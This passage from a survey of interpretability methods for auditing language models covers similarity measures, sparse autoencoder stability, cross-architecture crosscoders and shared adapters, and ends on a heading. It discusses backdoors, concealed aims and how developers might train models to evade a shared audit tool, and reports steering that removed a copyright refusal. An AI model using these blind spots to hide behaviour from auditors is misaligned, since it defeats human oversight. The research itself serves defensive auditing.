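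Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, while two four-layer models have only 16, and the best of 1,024 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 16.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that captions no longer match their pictures. They recompute the best-layer score after each of many shuffles and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. An unshuffled score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

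Across 204 pairs of language and image models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that models converge on overall geometry. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

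Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the correction can remove a trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the layer where it is highest sets the threshold, even if the best match is elsewhere. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the score does, the correction lowers larger models' scores more. After correction, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry "remains open".

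This shows that the correction is a possible cause of the missing trend, but it is weak evidence that the trend is real, because the comparison included only three sizes of LLaMA-1. Shi and colleagues also found that the way researchers rescale activations beforehand can reverse the result. In the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, a different rescaling changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

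The size of the test set matters just as much. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, and in such a small set two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing more similar is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million picture-caption pairs. The overlap between a language model and an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when they instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set. They infer that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

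Shi and colleagues reply that this fall occurs at least partly because the test becomes finer in a larger set, where the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each input. When they increased their own set from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap between language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the overlap between pairs of Pythia models trained from different random starts stayed almost level. A finer test therefore lowers the score only where models disagree in the details, which is close to what Koepke and colleagues had argued.

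*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers another reading, that agreement between models extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Its evidence comes from minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links. The overlap between two models' links also rises with ability after correction for chance, but the trend flattens when the lengths of the links must match too. Shi and colleagues found, however, that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the older measure.

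The comparisons between language models are more useful to an auditor. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models, from several families, detailed descriptions of pictures and ranked the distances between descriptions within each category. The rankings from different models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is strong agreement on fine details, but descriptions of ordinary pictures are unlikely to bring out the behaviour that an audit looks for. On the enlarged test sets, pairs of models trained on the same type of data had neighbour overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The language models in that comparison included the 3-billion- and 13-billion-weight versions of OpenLLaMA, so that comparison is weaker evidence about differences between developers.

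More training data may not be enough to make models alike. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and rebuild data, giving each network its own random start and its own data sample. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score at any finite amount of data. With the penalty, pairs did so reliably from 4,096 examples upward. Several of the team's predictions failed in more realistic image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models. It does show how a developer's minor training choice could affect the match between two models' internals.

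These papers agree that capable models overlap well above chance in which inputs they place near each other, at least at the level of broad categories. They disagree about whether distances also converge and how far the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer come closer to image models as they improve on reasoning tests. A regulator that required, say, a CKA of 0.8 would also have to specify the inputs and their number, the layers, the rescaling and the correction for chance, since each can change the result.

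### Do different models have the same features?

Similarity across thousands of texts doesn't tell an auditor whether two models both have a feature for deception, or for anything else in particular. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for matching features in SAEs trained on different models:

1. They ran the same text through both models. For each feature in one SAE, they found the feature in the other whose activity on the same tokens was most strongly correlated with it.
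2. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five most activating tokens had no keyword in common.
3. Where several features had the same partner, they removed those pairs as well.
4. They compared the arrangement of the remaining features in the two models, and checked the result against random pairings.

About 20% of the pairs typically remained after filtering. In the best-known comparison, between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the remaining features matched well. Lan and colleagues measured this with SVCCA, which finds the linear combinations of each model's features that correlate best. The score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which tests whether the distances between features match, gave only 0.195, also far above chance.

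Some groups of concepts matched better than others. Between two small Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same features were paired at random. Features for countries also matched between the Pythia models, but their score of 0.39 between two Gemma models could have been due to chance.

The high scores cover only the fifth of pairs that passed the filter, so they don't show that most features in either dictionary have a counterpart in the other. The comparison was also favourable, because every pair of models used the same tokenizer and most came from the same developer. For the Gemma models, Lan and colleagues used only 22,500 tokens of text, so a feature that is active once in a million tokens would probably not have appeared.

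### When the tool varies and the model does not

If a feature found in one model has no counterpart in another, the second model may lack the feature, or its sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have failed to isolate it. To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know how often two SAEs trained on the same model find different features.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one model with the same data and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared under a different seed. Fewer features reappeared with TopK SAEs than with an older method that penalizes total activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to break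 up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on small samples and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched the reference SAE's after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was already close to the reference in how well its copies of activations preserved the model's predictions. An auditor who compared the two SAEs on that measure alone would think them nearly interchangeable.

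| Comparison | What differs | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random seed | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Training data: 5 million or 500 million tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Training data: 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% |
| Lan and colleagues | The language model, and therefore the SAE | Typically 20% |

These percentages can't be subtracted from one another, because the rules for counting a match differ. But they show that much of the mismatch Lan and colleagues found could come from the SAEs, so their 20% is not a measure of how much two models have in common.

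More data would not necessarily make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same features if several conditions hold. One condition is that a single set of features, ignoring their order, describes the activations best. If several sets describe them equally well, two training runs can keep finding different ones.

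In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that this often happens. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. Features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The features that did not reappear each had little effect, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, however, these features occupied the same region of activation space in every run.

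Two surveyors can map the same field with different axes, one using north and east, the other northeast and northwest. If unstable features differ in this way, an auditor could compare whole regions between models even when single features don't correspond. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling distinct features from several seeds, without worsening reconstruction in their setting.

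Ignoring unstable features in a safety audit would still be unwise. Their average effect is small partly because they are rarely active. The trigger for a backdoor may also be a rare string of characters, so a feature that contributes little on ordinary text may still matter to an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

A practical safeguard is to train several SAEs on each model. If a feature appears in nine of ten runs on model A and in none of ten on model B, the models probably differ. If it appears in three of ten runs on each, comparing one run from each model could easily suggest a difference that isn't there. Training several SAEs multiplies the cost of the most expensive tool, although an auditor could start with one layer.

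Another option is to use the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) on both models. Galichin and colleagues applied a base model's SAE to its chat version and found that the features most specific to harmful instructions changed after chat training. Because they used only one SAE, random seeds can't explain the change. This method works only for models similar enough to use the same SAE, which usually means two versions of a model from the same developer.

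### Do the same circuits recur?

A circuit is a group of features or other components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. Two models could have the same features but combine them in different circuits. For instance, both might have a feature for harmful requests, but in one model that feature alone might trigger a refusal, while in the other the refusal might also depend on whether the user claims to be a doctor. An auditor who assumed that both models used the same circuit would misjudge how easily a user could get around the refusal.

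There is much less evidence on whether different models share circuits than on whether they share features. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied small networks that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks used the same general kind of algorithm, but their particular circuits differed. The networks were tiny and their task was precisely defined, so the result can't establish how often circuits recur in large language models.

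Some evidence suggests that mechanisms recur in larger models. Lan and colleagues cite Arditi and others, who found a direction that controls the refusal of harmful requests in each of 13 language models. Each model has its own direction, so the finding supports a common procedure more than a common instrument. The finding also doesn't cover the steps that lead a model to refuse.

Huh and colleagues review experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one image model to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between. The combined models worked well, so the later layers could use the other model's representations, but this doesn't show that both models would use them in the same way. At present, an auditor who has traced a circuit in one developer's model would have to trace it again in another developer's.

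### Features that only one model has

High average similarity can hide the feature an auditor is looking for. Suppose each of 1,024 texts has the same ten nearest neighbours in models A and B, except that one text activates a hidden feature in model B and moves far away from the others. That text may lose all its shared neighbours, which lowers the score by 1/1,024. It also drops out of the neighbour lists of about ten other texts, each of which loses a tenth of its overlap, so the score falls from 1 to about 0.998. If none of the texts activates the hidden feature, the score doesn't change.

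Model diffing is a more promising approach. Researchers directly compare the internals of two models to find what one has and the other lacks. Until recently, they mostly compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the method to models with different architectures.

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. Because every feature can help rebuild both models' activations, training favours features that the models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Their crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones, so training doesn't push the features reserved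 for one model to represent what both have in common.

The researchers trained these crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first matched stretches of text that covered the same words. They then had a language model describe the features, picked out those whose descriptions sounded concerning, and tested them by steering.

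| Model | Compared with | Feature found only in this model | Effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even a sandwich recipe |
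| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | ChatGPT identity | Says that it is ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers |

Suppressing one of these features led Qwen to give a more truthful answer to a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused to answer. Suppressing the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing to reproduce a protected work, although it then mostly made up the text. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political features because of earlier research, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism. Its discovery is therefore better evidence that the method can reveal something an auditor hasn't thought of.

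To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate the feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered each model with its version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. All the main features received the highest exclusivity score, so the crosscoder probably didn't miss a counterpart that a linear map could have found.

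"Exclusive" here means only that the test found no matching direction in Llama that produces the same behaviour. Llama may well be able to describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The test could also miss a more complicated, nonlinear counterpart.

Most of the features the method flagged as exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it as a first screen before closer checks. In tests on artificial data with known answers, their design found more of the truly exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also raised more false alarms. An auditor who has time to check the flagged features can reasonably accept the extra false alarms.

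The random seed also affects which features a crosscoder finds. In three training runs with the same settings, the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in only two. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could have missed the latter features, even though steering shows that they affect what the model writes.

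The results also depend on which models are paired. If both models had the same hidden behaviour, the crosscoder would probably represent it with shared features, and an auditor who read only the exclusive features would miss it. Comparing five developers' models in pairs would take ten crosscoders, and more if the training were repeated with new seeds. Like every tool that learns from recorded activations, a crosscoder can find a rare feature only if its training text activates it.

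## Using one tool on several models

An auditor can translate each model's activations into a form the tool can use, rather than refitting the tool to every model. This requires adapters, which are small learned maps between each model's activations and a space that several models share. The tool works in the shared space and doesn't change, so each new model needs only its own adapters. This works only if the models have enough in common internally, which the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would predict. Experiments have succeeded with several groups of small open models, mostly on common topics.

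### How many translators

One option is to build separate translators between every pair of models. Each translator works in one direction, so five models need 5 × 4 = 20 translators, and n models need n(n − 1).

With a shared space, each model needs an encoder that maps its activations into the space and a decoder that maps them back. An auditor can translate from model A to model B by applying A's encoder and then B's decoder. Adding a sixth model to a set of five requires one more encoder and decoder, whereas the pairwise approach would require ten more translators.

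Each pair contains two maps, so five models require 10 maps instead of 20, and ten models require 20 instead of 90. An auditor who only wants to apply a probe in the shared space can leave out the decoders.

### One dictionary for four models

The most thorough test of a shared dictionary comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained one SAE on four base models with 1 to 2 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Training repeats four steps:

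1. A program matches the text across tokenizers. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The program extends the shortest stretch of text until all four models' stretches match, then records each model's activation at the last token.
2. Each model's own encoder turns its activation into a score for every feature in the shared dictionary.
3. The models "vote" on which features to use. The program rescales each model's list of scores to the same overall size, adds the lists together and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Half of the time, it uses the scores of one randomly chosen model instead.
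4. Each model's own decoder rebuilds its activation from its scores for the chosen features. It also has to rebuild the activation from the other models' scores, after a correction for scale.

The rescaling in the third step prevents one model from deciding every vote. Suppose model A gives three features the scores (3, 4, 0) and model B gives them (0, 600, 800). Adding these scores puts the third feature first, because B's scores are so much larger. Dividing each list by the square root of its summed squares gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The second feature, which both models scored highly, now wins with a total of 1.4. When Ognev and colleagues left out this step, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

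The single-model votes prepare the dictionary for actual use, when an auditor has only one model to examine. The cross-rebuilding in the fourth step gives each feature the same meaning in every model. In one test, one model's scores captured 60% of the variation in another's activations with cross-rebuilding, but only about 4% without it.

With features selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary captured 80.3% of the variation in activations on average. Separate SAEs for the four models captured 83.1%, so the shared one retained 96.6% of their performance. For a typical feature, the scores in two models correlated at about 0.79. When the researchers trained separate SAEs and matched each feature with its best counterpart in another model, the typical correlation was about 0.43. Even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different random seeds reached only 0.77.

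Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the training procedure pushes the models toward it. But the agreement held on Wikipedia text that the dictionary had not been trained on, where the typical correlation was 0.72. With a shared dictionary, the auditor also doesn't have to compare separate dictionaries that differ partly by chance, though another training run might still produce a different shared dictionary.

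The shared SAE reduces labeling work, since one description of a feature can serve all four models. But it has about 478 million parameters, as many as four separate SAEs combined.

### Shared labels and shared effects

Ognev and colleagues tested whether labels transfer by having a language model describe 100 features and scoring each description on all four models. Only 17% of the descriptions were clear enough on at least one model to pass the cut-off, but those averaged a clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across the four models. Few descriptions passed for the separate SAEs either, so the low rate seems to come from automatic labelling and not from sharing one SAE across models.

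The researchers also labelled 90 features separately for each model, without comparing the labels until the end. For 88 of them, the labels for all four models named the same concept. The researchers had picked these features partly because their activity matched across the models, so the result can't be extended to the whole dictionary.

Ognev and colleagues tested whether a feature with the same meaning also plays the same role in different models. They gave each labelled feature one score for its relation to the input and another for its relation to the output. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. Both correlations are moderate and well below those for the features' activity.

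Steering gave similarly mixed results. Amplifying a feature for geological layers moved all four models' writing toward that subject, but amplifying features for month names or citation years had no such effect in any of them. An auditor could therefore use a shared label as a first guess about what a feature represents, but would have to test the feature's effect on each model.

### Attaching a new model

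Retraining the dictionary for every new release would change its features and make old labels useless. Ognev and colleagues instead froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. They tested this four times, each time training the dictionary on three of their four models and attaching the remaining one afterward. Used alone, the attached model's encoder and decoder captured 97–98% as much variation as that model's dedicated SAE did. Each attachment took 45 to 49 minutes on one graphics processor.

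The method also worked for three models outside the original four. On Qwen3.5-2B, which uses hybrid attention, it reached 97% of the performance of the model's own SAE. On the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, it did slightly better than the models' own SAEs.

The results depend heavily on the training recipe. In a first attempt with Qwen3.5, the original models always selected the features during training, and the attached model reached less than half of its own SAE's performance when it had to select them alone. Letting it select the features half of the time during training fixed the problem. A standard for attaching models would have to specify such details and require a test under the conditions in which the auditor will use the tool.

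A more basic limitation is that a frozen dictionary has no entry for a concept that only the new model represents. The new encoder must express that concept through existing features or leave it out. Reconstruction scores are unlikely to show the omission, because rare cases count for little in them. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 features in the original dictionary that each responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model, which makes them better suited to searching for unusual behaviour.

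### A shared space for several kinds of tool

SharedSAE ties the shared space to one dictionary. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built the Universal Activation Bus, a shared space to which an auditor can later add probes, SAEs or verbalizers. They trained it on four source models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 families.

The researchers recorded activations halfway through each model's layers, at points where every tokenizer ended a token. They put the entries on a common scale and reduced the correlations between them. An encoder E then maps each activation to a list of 3,072 numbers, and a decoder D maps that list back. Each combines a linear adapter for the particular model with a small network common to all of them. For the activations h_A and h_B of two models on the same text, training aims for

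D_A(E_A(h_A)) ≈ h_A and D_B(E_A(h_A)) ≈ h_B.

The first condition preserves the information in model A's activation, and the second makes it readable in model B's terms. Training also pulls different models' representations of the same text together in the shared space and pushes representations of different texts apart.

To attach another model, Kim and colleagues trained only its linear adapters and froze everything else. They trained the new encoder to map each text to the average position of the four source models, and the new decoder to recover the original activation. This requires the same texts for every model but no labels. An adapter pair has 13 to 25 million parameters for the main models in the study, far fewer than a large SAE.

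Kim and colleagues attached OLMo-2-7B in this way and then applied nine probes that they had fitted only to the four source models. The probes covered properties such as toxicity, sycophancy and emotion. Their average AUROC (the same measure as Tsatsos's AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the source models. Probes fitted separately to each source model averaged 0.963, so sharing probes did not lower the average on those models.

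The weakest result on OLMo was 0.853, for a probe that separates ambiguous from unambiguous questions in a test of social bias. On the source models, the same probe scored at least 0.956. An auditor who looked only at the average would miss this drop.

Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence that the probes detect the properties they are named for. The toxicity probe, for example, had to distinguish toxic online comments from news articles, which it could do by style alone. The sycophancy probe had to distinguish ordinary questions from prompts that ask the model whether it is sure. Neither probe had to detect a model flattering a user or hiding something. AUROC also doesn't depend on the auditor's alarm threshold, and Tsatsos found that thresholds transfer less well than rankings, even between related models.

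An SAE in the shared space also transferred to OLMo, a model it had never been trained on. On matching texts, the SAE activated 32 features for each model, and any two models, including OLMo, typically had about 24 of them in common. Its reconstructions of OLMo's activations were less faithful than those of OLMo's own SAE. Replacing the real activations with them raised OLMo's prediction error by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for its own SAE.

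### How much text an adapter needs

Kim and colleagues normally fitted the adapters for a new model on 100,000 matched positions in text, but 10,000 worked nearly as well by one measure. With 10,000, they could match a text's representation in OLMo to the same text's representation among 3,600 candidates from another model 99.6% of the time. With 3,000, they succeeded about 89% of the time.

Matching an activation to the right text is easier than preserving everything in it. After a round trip into the shared space and back, OLMo's activations kept 70% of their variation with 10,000 positions and 73% with 100,000. Those of Qwen3-14B, the largest model attached, kept only 59%, although text matching was almost perfect. Kim and colleagues suspect that the shared space is too narrow for wider models, but the models also differ in other ways. Qwen3-14B's adapter would pass an audit standard based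 on text matching alone, despite losing 41% of the variation.

### Borrowing a verbalizer

A shared space also lets an auditor use a tool built for one model on others. Kim and colleagues tried this with a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. They connected that model to the shared space, translated other models' activations into Qwen's, and used the unchanged NLA to describe them.

They measured how much survived by training a classifier to guess from a description which of nine kinds of text had produced it. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right for 95.3% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, 88–94% of those from the four source models, and 84.9% of those from OLMo.

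Almost all of OLMo's shortfall came from texts expressing positive or negative sentiment. The classifier recognized only 6% of them, compared with 86–100% for each of the other kinds of text. Yet the shared sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information had reached the shared space and must have been lost in the translation to Qwen2.5-7B or in the description. An auditor could not tell from a fluent description that such a loss had occurred. Even the successful descriptions sometimes differed in names and other details, so they are better evidence of a text's general subject than of specific facts.

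*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a verbalizer designed for several models from the start. Its adapter turns an activation into a short series of artificial tokens that a second language model, the decoder, can read. The researchers first train the adapter so that the decoder can reconstruct the original text from these tokens. They then train both parts to answer questions about the text, such as what a person's profession was.

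To use the decoder on another model, researchers can freeze it and train only a new adapter. They tested this with Qwen3-4B as the decoder and scored answers by how close their meaning was to a reference answer. On Llama-3.1-8B's activations, a decoder trained on Qwen's activations scored 0.346, compared with 0.369 for one trained on Llama's. On Qwen's activations, a decoder trained on Llama's did as well as one trained on Qwen's (0.347 and 0.344). The paper also reports similar scores for two Gemma 3 models and the 34-billion-weight Yi-1.5-34B.

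These results improve on earlier attempts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that using one model to describe another's activations gave inconsistent results or failed, depending on the method. It also raised the problem of knowing which verbalizer to believe when two describe the same activation differently. Better adapters don't solve this problem.

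*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports an experiment in which the researchers removed the activation and kept the trained decoder. The decoder still did much better on classification questions than an untrained one, because it had learned which answers were likely, but it did much worse at retrieving facts. An auditor should therefore ask the same questions with the activation removed, and disregard any answer that stays the same.

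The adapters are also more limited than the word "universal" suggests. Each works for one layer of one model, and the tests used texts of at most 64 tokens. An auditor looking for concealed aims in a long conversation would be using the tool on much longer texts than those in the tests.

### Translating into an existing dictionary

An auditor can also skip the shared training and fit each new model to a dictionary that already has labels. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this with a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They ran the same texts through Gemma and a second model, then looked for a single matrix that best related the two sets of activations. The best method restricted the matrix to rotations and reflections.

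With this matrix, they could take a labelled feature, such as one for chess, and find the corresponding direction in the other model. In a test with 454 features of Llama-3.1-8B, the method nearly always ranked the correct feature first. It was less reliable at identifying the individual texts that activate a feature. Across GPT-2 and several Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. Average precision, which is low when many of the top-ranked texts are false alarms, was only 0.36 to 0.49, though random ranking would give 0.046.

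The method is therefore better for finding places worth examining than for deciding whether a particular text shows a property. Ognev and colleagues also tested this type of linear alignment on their own dictionary. It captured 69% as much variation as Gemma's dedicated SAE, while their trained encoder and decoder captured 98% as much.

### Models that did not align

The results for the Universal Activation Bus apply only to models that passed a screening test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each of nine candidate models and Llama-3.2-3B. They then checked how often a translated activation was closer to Llama's activation for the same text than to its activations for 4,095 other texts.

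| Candidate | Correct text found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | Kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | Dropped |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | Dropped |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | Dropped |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | Dropped |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | Dropped |

No candidate fell between 5% and 90%, and using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference split the candidates the same way. The shared probes and the borrowed NLA worked on models already known to align, while five of the nine candidates never reached that stage. Researchers can reasonably limit a study this way, but a regulator can't exempt a developer because its model is hard to align. A developer that wanted to avoid the common tool would also have a reason to build such a model.

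Because the division is clear and the test needs no labels, an auditor can find out early and with little effort whether this kind of adapter might work.

A model that fails the test may still be possible to connect. Gemma-3-4B failed, yet *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports reading the chat version of the same model about as well as the others it tested. Its standard adapter is nonlinear and has about 241 million parameters. SharedSAE also worked with a smaller Gemma model. More powerful adapters may overcome the problem, but nobody has yet run all these methods on the same models with the same tests. A larger adapter also does more of the reading itself, so the part that auditors share makes up less of the whole instrument.

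Similar tokenizers may also help. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, used a linear map to pass one model's last-layer activations to another model's output head, the part that turns activations into predicted tokens. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the resulting text correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers split text the same way. The tokenizers agreed on at least 67% of tokens in pairs with good results and at most 24% in pairs that failed. Text quality was also poor whenever the model supplying the activations had fewer than 4 billion weights.

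### Whether a model can use a translated activation

An auditor who reads a translated activation needs it to contain the right information. Testing what that information does also requires putting the activation into a model and seeing whether the model can use it. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) illustrates the difference between these requirements.

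Zhang and Xin translated activations from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M with a linear map. The translations looked very close to the real activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. They then inserted the translations into the larger model while it answered questions that require several steps of reasoning.

| What the larger model received | Outputs containing the right answer |
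|---|---|
| Its own activations only | 8.8% |
| Its own activations plus a small translated addition | 9.3% |
| Translated activations instead of its own | 0.3% |
| The same replacement, corrected for size | 0.8% |

The small gain in the second row could be due to chance. The replacements nearly eliminated correct answers, and correcting their size hardly helped. Reinserting the model's own activations the same way changed nothing, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the drop. Both models are very weak at this task, which would make a real benefit hard to detect, and Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models and this task. The harm is clear, however, and the similarity score did not predict it.

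Kim and colleagues had more success with a less demanding test. They replaced only the activation at the last token of a text, halfway through the receiving model, with a translated one. The receiving model then predicted the same next token as it normally would in 72–88% of cases. Two different models made the same prediction only 59–67% of the time, so the translated activation was usable. But the receiving model could still use its own activations for the earlier tokens, which Zhang and Xin's replacement did not allow.

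Gorbett and Jana tested how the choice of layer affects mapping activations between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used the receiving model's output head to answer multiple-choice questions from the mapped activations. With the last layer, accuracy was 70% in one direction and 58% in the other, the same as the source models achieved on their own. With layers a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up, accuracy was zero. They conclude that the models have compatible outputs but not necessarily shared reasoning.

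The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because an output head normally reads only the last layer. Even a perfect translation of a middle layer would probably have failed this test. The Universal Activation Bus used middle layers and still supported probes and next-token predictions. The zeros do show that an adapter shouldn't be judged by its success at the last layer when the audit will use a different one.

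An auditor can therefore be more confident when using an adapter to read a model's activations than when using it to steer the model. If suppressing a shared "deception" direction didn't change a model's behaviour, the direction might play no part in that behaviour, or the adapter's translation might have missed the direction that does.

### What this means for leading developers' models

The four methods differ in how much work remains for each new model:

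| Method | Fitted for each new model | Text used for fitting | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ognev and colleagues | Encoder and decoder the size of an SAE | About 4 million matched positions | 2 billion weights |
| Kim and colleagues | Pair of linear adapters | 10,000 to 100,000 matched positions | 14.8 billion |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Adapter for each layer | 469,000 texts and 950,000 questions with answers | 34 billion |
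| Puri and colleagues | One matrix for each layer | 500,000 passages (50,000 nearly as good) | 8 billion |

All of these models have public weights, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. If capable models do grow more alike, larger ones could be easier to connect. But the wider models attached to the Universal Activation Bus lost information, which suggests that larger models could be harder to connect, although a wider shared space might solve that.

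The studies' subject matter is a greater concern than size. They tested whether tools could recognize numbers, chess, mathematics or toxic comments, which every general-purpose model encounters in training. Puri and colleagues also searched for features related to secrets and deception, and found some in Llama. But a feature that responds to stories about secrets is not evidence that the model is keeping a secret. None of the four studies applied its shared tool to a model with a planted behaviour.

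Training the adapters may even make such a behaviour harder to find. The bus's encoder for a new model is trained to match the source models' average position on each text. If the new model has a concealed aim that the others lack, that average doesn't reflect it, so preserving the aim does not improve the encoder's alignment. The encoder is also trained to make the original activation recoverable, which favours preserving the aim, but only on texts that activate it. If the aim is active at one in 100,000 text positions, a random sample of 10,000 positions has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

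The fitting data could include texts chosen to provoke suspicious behaviour, though this helps only with behaviour auditors have thought of. Auditors could also examine what is lost in the round trip through the shared space, since anything unique to one model is more likely to be lost.

Sharing also saves much less on probes than it could on SAEs and verbalizers, where labelling and training are expensive. To verify that a shared probe works on a new model, an auditor needs labelled texts and the model's activations on them. The auditor could use the same material to fit a new probe, which has a few thousand numbers, instead of an adapter, which has many millions. The main advantage of a shared probe is that it applies one rule to every model, which makes scores easier to compare.

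A shared tool would also have weaknesses. One wrong label would mislead auditors about every connected model. If the tool were public, developers could train their models against it, and it would stay the same from one audit to the next, unlike a newly fitted probe.

All of this requires activations from each developer, recorded at an agreed layer on the same texts. If the auditor only needs to read activations, the developer could run the texts and hand over the results without sharing the weights. The auditor would then have to trust that the activations came from the model the developer deploys. Steering tests would still require white-box access. Each new base model needs new adapters, so the developer would have to provide access again.

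## Whether the tools find hidden behaviour, and whether they do so on every model

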